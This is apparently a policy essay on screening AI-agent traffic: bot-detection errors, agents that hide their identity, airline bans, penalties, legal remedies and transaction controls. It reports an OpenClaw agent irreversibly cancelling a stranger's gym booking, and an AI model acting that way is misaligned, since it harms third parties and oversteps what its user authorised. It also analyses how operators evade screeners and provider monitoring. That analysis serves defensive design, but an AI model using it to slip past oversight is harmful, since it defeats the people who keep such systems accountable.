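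A challenge gives a wrongly flagged person a way through. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) detects bots by contradictions in what their browsers report. Its false positive rate on real users was low, and privacy tools caused some of the errors. The paper recommends showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, and storing the result in a cookie so that the same person seldom faces another. But people who use privacy tools often delete their cookies too, so the people most likely to be wrongly flagged would benefit least from the stored result.

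Some sites treat suspected bots differently without disclosing it. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) warns that a site may serve an automated browser different content than it shows people, and that studies of the web may therefore describe only the sites that did not block the researchers' software, without this being apparent. A person who receives an altered page by mistake is worse off than one who gets a CAPTCHA, because they don't know there is anything to complain about.

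### Why agents have reason to stay silent

If screeners inspect only traffic declared as AI, operators who declare theirs face delays and inspection that others avoid. Operators with nothing to hide may accept this, but an operator who expects a screener to stop a message will leave out the declaration. Screeners then end up reading messages from the agents that pose the least risk.

Amazon's robots.txt file gives a small example of the same incentive. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) examined the file in September and found that it barred 99 named agents, including Google's shopping agent, from the whole store. Unnamed crawlers could read product pages but had to stay out of the cart and account pages. Meta had published no name for Muse, so no rule in the file could single it out, and had told users that the agent's browsing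 "will appear as your activity". Amazon blocked Muse twelve days after its launch.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant.

Many agents don't identify themselves as AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published a stable name and IP address range that websites could check. Six looked like ordinary visitors because they used a browser name like Chrome's and a home or local network address. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. These figures count products, so they don't show how much traffic is undeclared, and a company may disclose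 more than its documents mention. More agents have begun signing their requests since the survey.

If a regime also screened unattested traffic, an agent would gain nothing by leaving out its signature unless it borrowed a person's credential. But people would then have to prove they were human to keep their messages private. The screener would read the messages of anyone who could not or would not do so, even though the exemption from screening was meant for all people.

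### Outright bans on agents

United Airlines now refuses agents unless it has given them written permission. Its website terms of 11 November 2026 cover any software that searches for, books, buys or manages travel on its site or app with full or partial autonomy, even if a person approves each step (Search Engine Journal, *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*). The terms include agent features built into browsers but exempt search engines, ordinary browsers and assistive technology. United can cancel agents' bookings without notice, though it will honour those made before 11 November. It has not yet given any third-party agent permission.

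United's stated reasons are mainly about security. Customers who share a login with an assistant may expose personal data, and the assistant may buy something or spend air miles by mistake. Passengers must also confirm at check-in that their bags contain no explosives or other banned items, which United says only a person can do. That is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in but not out of fare searches.

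Control over customers also seems to matter. Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, said he did not want "to create another middleman". Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that searches cost airlines money and that United surely wants to avoid paying for a surge of them from bots (*United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

Other companies have chosen differently. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, while Southwest lets people search for its flights through ChatGPT and then buy them on its own site. Delta lets agents book through a customer's account and holds the customer responsible, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. American Airlines requires third-party AI tools to have its express written permission and may deny access at its "sole and unfettered discretion".

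A ban is the largest possible penalty for an agent that declares itself. Travellers who want an agent to search United's site have no approved way to do it, so they must hide the agent or search the site themselves. A ban also blocks harmless uses along with harmful ones. Michael Zureik, an adviser to the identity company Indicio, gives the example of Sarah, whose household assistant redeems 120,000 air miles overnight without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or a thief may have hijacked the account. Refusing every agent would stop the thief, but it would also stop Sarah's assistant from watching fares. Zureik expects such bans to be short-lived, though Indicio sells the kind of credential he thinks should replace them.

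United has not said how it detects agents. It has found relatively few agent bookings so far, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. When agents are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and agents placed 504 of them, or about 1 in 635,000. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human orders would have flagged about 32,000 that week, more than 60 for each agent order. Uber's count may leave out agents that passed for customers, but most flags would still be wrong unless there were tens of thousands of those agents. If agents were similarly rare among an airline's customers, and it cancelled every ticket such a detector flagged, most of those tickets would be ones people had booked themselves.

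### Whether rewards or penalties would change the choice

A service could instead give agents a reason to declare themselves. Pattison and colleagues propose a bargain in which agents identify their purpose and whom they act for, the platform discloses its rules for agents, and users may normally have an agent do whatever they may do themselves on the platform. They argue that the agent only exercises a right its user already has. Some merchants already offer the main reward, access. Shopify confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform at about the time Amazon was blocking it, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026).

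The promise of access should lead shopping assistants to declare themselves, because they are useless to their customers if they are turned away at the checkout. Access is a weaker incentive for a sender that only wants to persuade. A fraudster's agent doesn't need faster pages or an approved checkout, and if declaring itself means that a screener reads its messages, no reward a forum could plausibly offer would make up for that.

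Penalties for hiding could reach more operators, but they depend on detection. Suppose that hiding is worth *g* to an operator for each message and that the service catches a share *s* of hidden messages. A penalty *L* deters the operator only if

*sL* > *g*, so *L* must be greater than *g*/*s*.

If a detector also flags a share *f* of human messages, and the service applies the same penalty to them, each innocent message carries an expected cost of at least *gf*/*s*. This cost is higher with worse detectors, because they need harsher penalties and impose them on more innocent people. If *g* is £1 and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the penalty has to exceed £1.05 and costs innocent people about 1p a message on average. With the figures that Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars on 50-token passages (22% and 5%), the penalty has to exceed £4.55 and the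 average cost rises to about 23p.

An operator can also escape a penalty by starting again under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies markets in which an agent can take the value entrusted to it, abandon its reputation and pay to build a new identity. If a new identity is cheap enough, the threat of losing a reputation may no longer keep the agent honest. The same applies to account bans. If a replacement account costs £2 and a service catches a tenth of hidden messages, the expected loss is 20p a message, so the operator gains whenever hiding a message is worth more than 20p. A person with one long-standing account loses far more from the same ban.

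The penalty would have to fall on someone who can't easily be replaced, and unattested traffic doesn't show who that is. In the United States, anti-hacking law now offers websites little help against companies that make agents for a user's own browser. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out Amazon's injunction against Perplexity on 4 August 2026 because the user, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing the store. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose shoppers to criminal liability for using an assistant. They did not decide cases in which a company's own servers contact the website. Muse might be such a case because it runs its browser on a remote virtual machine.

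Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, but those bind the shopper. Pattison and colleagues report that a product executive at X threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style automation. Such threats may make people more careful about which agents they use, but the company that decided whether the agent would identify itself faces few of the consequences.

Lawmakers could place the duty on that company instead. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act already requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The article covers what people are told, so it probably doesn't require an agent browsing a shop to notify the shop's server. A wider duty would probably work on firms like Meta, which have assets and can't easily change their identity. It would be unlikely to deter someone running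 an open model at home to commit fraud, who has already accepted the risk of a much heavier penalty. Rewards and penalties could therefore get most commercial agents to identify themselves, while the agents that advocates of screening fear most would remain unattested.

### Who fails the checks

Many people share a network address without knowing it. Internet providers with too few addresses use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public address. The older address system, IPv4, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and most of the largest blocks went to North America and Europe decades ago. Providers in much of Africa and parts of Asia therefore rely more heavily on sharing.

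In a 2025 Cloudflare study, *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to find these shared addresses and compared them with others. By Cloudflare's own scoring, the median share of requests from bots was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for the rest. The means were 7% and 13.1%, respectively. Yet the shared addresses were rate-limited three times as often.

Giotsas and Fayed think the threefold difference probably arose because Cloudflare's customers had set limits per address, which many ordinary visitors sharing an address can exceed together. The detector scored shared addresses no worse, so it wasn't the cause. If a site allows 100 requests a minute from an address and 500 people share it, each can make one request every five minutes. Under the same rule, an operator who rents 1,000 home addresses can make 100,000 requests a minute. Because the threefold difference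 counts addresses rather than people, it understates how many more people the limits affect.

Users of Tor and of virtual private networks (VPNs) also share addresses, but by choice. Tor relays traffic through several computers, and a website sees only the last one's address, which an abuser may have used a minute earlier. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) found that 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Tor users or gave them a worse service. Searles and colleagues describe the evidence that Tor users face more and harder CAPTCHAs as anecdotal. *TorPolice* (2017) proposes letting each service set its own access rules for anonymous visitors, so that it could restrain abuse without blocking all of Tor.

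People with unusual browsers have a related problem, because anti-tracking settings can produce the contradictions that bot detectors look for. A better detector may not help them. *FP-Inconsistent* could find more contradictions by collecting more details about each browser, but the paper acknowledges that this would threaten privacy.

Challenges can block disabled people completely. Blind people can't solve picture puzzles, and in a 2009 study by Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender they solved fewer than half of the audio alternatives on the first attempt. Newer checks often rely on how visitors move and type instead of a puzzle, but researchers have published hardly any false positive rates for people who use assistive software. United's exemption for assistive technology doesn't settle what happens if someone who can't use an airline's website relies on an AI agent to do so, because the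 program is then exempt as assistive technology but forbidden as an agent.

Requiring proof of personhood shifts the burden to people without the right device or papers. Apple's Private Access Tokens need iOS 16, which iPhones older than the iPhone 8 can't run. According to Pew Research Center surveys, about nine in ten American adults own a smartphone, but fewer than eight in ten of those aged 65 and over do. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Many countries in those regions also depend on shared IP addresses, so some people there would have trouble both avoiding suspicion and proving they are human.

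Libraries or post offices could check people in person and issue credentials that don't need a recent phone. This would take staff and money, and a person with no documents would still need somebody to vouch for them. If a service can't offer an alternative, a measure weaker than blocking, such as a short delay, would at least let these people keep using it.

### Answering a false accusation

Universities have the most experience with people who have to prove that they wrote something. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades based on its answers, though ChatGPT could not reliably identify its own writing. At least one student responded with time-stamped Google Docs drafts. Moira Olmsted, an autistic student at Central Methodist University in Missouri, received a zero after a detector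 flagged her work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that she got the grade reversed but then began recording her screen as she wrote in case it happened again.

Drafts and recordings are useful because they show a text developing over time. They don't prove that its author had no help, since a person can copy from another screen and an agent can type slowly into a document. They also reveal more about the writer's life than the finished text does. Earlier writing in the same style is also evidence, and someone whose ordinary prose resembles a model's might need it most.

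Someone who sends a chat message or makes a purchase usually has no draft to show. A passenger whom an airline takes for an agent could offer to confirm the booking on a video call, but that would show only that a real person wanted the ticket. Under terms like United's, which forbid even supervised agents, the passenger would have to show that no software did the clicking, and the airline has the best records of that.

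European law gives people some access to such records. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a bot score that one company calculates and another uses to close an account. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a company can't refuse just by calling its method a trade secret.

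These rights probably don't cover a slow page or a single CAPTCHA, because the effect is too small. The EU's Digital Services Act covers some lesser decisions about what people post. A hosting service that removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its terms must give reasons and say whether it used automated means. Larger platforms must also offer a free complaint procedure that isn't decided by software alone, and users can take the dispute to an independent body. But the duty to give reasons doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform that mistakes a small trader for a spam bot might also withhold the explanation.

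The Act also does not help a shopper whom a store refuses to serve, because the shopper has posted nothing. The United States has no general equivalent of either law, so an American's options depend largely on the company's terms. Even where an appeal exists, the decision may come too late. The independent bodies in Europe normally have up to 90 days to decide, which may be soon enough to restore a forum account but not to help a passenger whose flight leaves that evening.

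## Designs that depend less on telling the two apart

Fewer people would have to contest false accusations if a screening regime did not need to decide whether each sender was a person or a machine. How often it has to decide depends on what it screens and where. A regime could screen text at the company that runs the model, screen only agents that declare themselves, or screen every message regardless of who wrote it. It could also control payments and other consequential actions instead of screening messages.

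One case can test all four. Suppose an operator runs an open-weight model on a home computer and has an agent write to 10,000 people, urging them to oppose a planned reservoir. The agent signs each letter with the name of an invented local resident. At 200 tokens a letter and 30 tokens a second, it finishes in under 19 hours. The letters travel through a service that carries 80 million messages a day from people, 10 million from declared agents and 10 million from undeclared ones.

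### Screening at the model provider

A company that runs a model can identify the text the model wrote without a detector. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that the company can also see all of an agent's inputs and outputs. The company can therefore keep logs, flag misuse as it happens, or pause a large transaction until the user approves it.

Providers already do some of this monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* list these periods for customers who connect their own software to a model:

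| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content left out |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days as standard, or up to 2 years if a classifier flags them (7 years for the classifier's scores) |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
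| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation after a classifier flags suspicious activity | Up to 90 days, with customers on a Master Agreement exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, with exemptions for some approved projects |

Retention matters because one letter about a reservoir is harmless, and only the full set of letters shows that a single customer is writing as thousands of residents. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. In June 2026 Anthropic made 30 days' retention a condition of using its most capable models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company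 was backing away from this requirement after businesses objected. But according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, retention was still the default in November, with a temporary exception for eligible customers' internal applications, and real-time classifiers still checked all traffic.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty, since OpenAI's existing safety systems judge each interaction alone when it keeps no data. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across interactions and shows staff only the type and severity of a problem. The content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys the customer holds.

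Provider screening avoids classifying senders, but it still examines human communication. People write the prompts, and they paste in other people's words. If a tenant asks Claude to answer an email from her landlord, the classifiers process the landlord's email too. Anthropic says that its staff can't read retained conversations by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that it logs each access. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that because agents' records can reveal so much about their users, a government could watch people more easily through a few central companies.

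The provider can also see preparations that a recipient can't. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social networks. But an operator can spread the work over several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and that it could do so only because Anthropic had published its findings.

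An operator can also work without a hosted model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the closest real parallel to the reservoir letters. In October 2025 a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which included sending complaints to politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mention teams running DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back.

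The reservoir operator has no reason to come back. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud companies could watch for large deployments of agents, but this deployment runs for less than a day on a home computer.

### Screening only declared agents

A service that screens only declared agents needs no detector, so it never mistakes a person for a machine. It still screens some human writing, because an agent may post its user's own words or quote somebody else's. It would miss the reservoir letters, since their operator has a strong reason not to declare the agent.

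Declared agents are still worth checking, because an agent can do harm that its user never intended. Holistic AI (2026) reports that an Australian man asked an OpenClaw agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and could not undo this. Neither the man nor the software's developers needed to hide anything, so a rule requiring such agents to declare themselves would have had a fair chance of working. To prevent the harm, though, the screener would also have had to recognise that an ordinary-looking cancellation was for somebody else's place.

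### Screening every message

Screening every message removes the need to determine who wrote it or to decide how much AI help makes a letter machine-made. An agent cannot avoid screening by using a person's credential. If a reader repeats a machine's argument in a message to a friend, the screener checks that message too.

The cost to privacy depends on how good a detector the regime would otherwise have used. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a content test catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly holds back 1% of harmless ones. Suppose too that its errors are independent of the detector's and that all the human messages are harmless:

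| Which undeclared messages the content test reads | Human messages inspected a day | Human messages held back | Dangerous AI messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate | 800,000 | 8,000 | 86% |
| Those flagged by a detector with 22% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate | 4 million | 40,000 | 20% |
| All of them | 80 million | 800,000 | 90% |

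The second row uses Janga and Zhan's measured rates for Binoculars on 50-token passages. With the better detector, screening every message stops only a few more dangerous messages but inspects a hundred times as many human ones. With the weaker detector, it stops more than four times as many dangerous messages but requires twenty times as much inspection. The argument for screening every message is therefore strongest where detection is poor, as it may be for short or disguised messages. On services with end-to-end encryption, the company can't read messages in transit, so the test would have to run on each user's device.

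Some companies already apply universal screening to one narrow kind of content. OpenAI scans for child sexual abuse material in the images and files that customers submit, even when it doesn't keep those customers' other content. Harmful persuasion is much harder to define than such material. A letter opposing a reservoir is lawful, and a real resident might send the same one.

Screening letters for suspicious similarities might hold back a real campaign and deliver a false one. Residents who copy a campaign group's template send nearly identical text, while the agent can word all 10,000 of its letters differently.

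### Controlling the action instead of the sender

Loosemore proposes controls that work even when a service can't tell whether a person or an agent is clicking. If an agent carries evidence of its user's permission, the service checks it. With or without that evidence, the service also safeguards every consequential action through a spending cap, a fresh request for the person to confirm, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

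Suppose Ana's account at a shop lets anyone who is logged in spend up to £100 without her approval. Her agent, working in her own browser, orders a £400 coffee machine. The shop holds the order and sends the price and delivery address to her phone for approval. If she approves it, she gets a receipt and has a day to cancel. The shop doesn't need to know whether she or the agent placed the order. The same check would also stop a thief who had her password, and let Ana catch a mistyped quantity.

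The confirmation has to reach Ana by a route that the agent doesn't control. Muse can read its user's email, so it might be able to approve its own purchase through an emailed confirmation link. A shared login creates a similar problem. Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, says in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* that an agent with a person's login can get all of that person's access, even if it needs only a little. According to Fortune (2026), a signed record of the user's permission, like the delegation token, would let a shop refuse a purchase that the user had forbidden, even if the account allowed it.

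These controls cost honest users time. As the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, an agent that seeks confirmation for every small action turns automated shopping back into an ordinary checkout. A higher cap means fewer interruptions but a larger possible loss. The records needed to settle disputes also have a privacy cost, because they can reveal spending habits or financial trouble, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*

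Controls of this kind suit transactions because the service itself carries out the harmful step. It can hold a payment before the money moves, measure the risk in pounds, check with the person who would bear the loss, and often reverse the payment later. The gym could have protected its members by accepting cancellations only from whoever held the booking. If a payment can't be reversed, the victim may still be compensated. When fraudsters trick someone in the UK into sending a bank transfer, the payment firm must usually reimburse the victim, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally (Freshfields, 2026). Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents similarly. Loosemore is less sure that methods developed for payments will work for benefits, health or housing.

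A persuasive message can do harm just by being read. Asking the sender to confirm it doesn't help, because the sender wants it to go out. The recipient has to read the message to judge it, and deleting it afterwards doesn't restore their earlier opinion. A service can limit how many strangers an account writes to, but that limit applies equally to manipulative letters and harmless messages such as wedding invitations.

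Fraud falls between the two, since it starts with persuasion but usually ends in a payment. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a fake dating agency pressed Indonesian men to make larger and larger transfers. A bank could have intervened at each transfer without reading any of the conversation. Asking "are you sure?" is a weak safeguard when the customer has already been deceived, so a delay or a call from the bank would probably work better. Political influence campaigns like the one against Takaichi need no payment from their targets, so a bank can't interrupt them this way.

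### What happens to the 10,000 letters

Suppose the message service lets each account write to 50 strangers a day. An operator with one account would need 200 days to send 10,000 letters. With 200 accounts, the agent could send them all in one day without exceeding the limit. If an account costs £2, as in the earlier example, that adds £400, or 4p a letter. The service might therefore have its best chance of noticing when somebody opens the 200 accounts, before the agent has written to anyone.

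| Where the regime screens | What it must classify | When somebody would notice the letters | Human messages inspected on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the model provider | Misuse, but not origin, since the provider runs the model | Never, unless the operator also uses a hosted model | None on the message service, but whatever people type or paste into hosted models |
| At declared agents | Harmful content, but not origin, since the agent declares it | Never | Any human words that the 10 million declared messages contain |
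| At every message | Harmful content, but not origin | At delivery, if the screener recognises harm in a letter or a link between letters | All 80 million a day |
| At consequential actions | Which actions are risky, but not who performs them | When someone opens accounts in bulk, or when one account tries to reach a 51st stranger in a day | None, though people who exceed the limit have to wait |

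The campaign against Takaichi offers some support for limits on accounts. By the user's own count, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and most of the posts that OpenAI found had attracted no engagement from real audiences. Those posts were public, so platforms could compare them. A service that doesn't read private letters would have to rely on how the accounts were opened and how fast they wrote to strangers. An operator who bought 200 established accounts and used each one slowly could avoid both signs.
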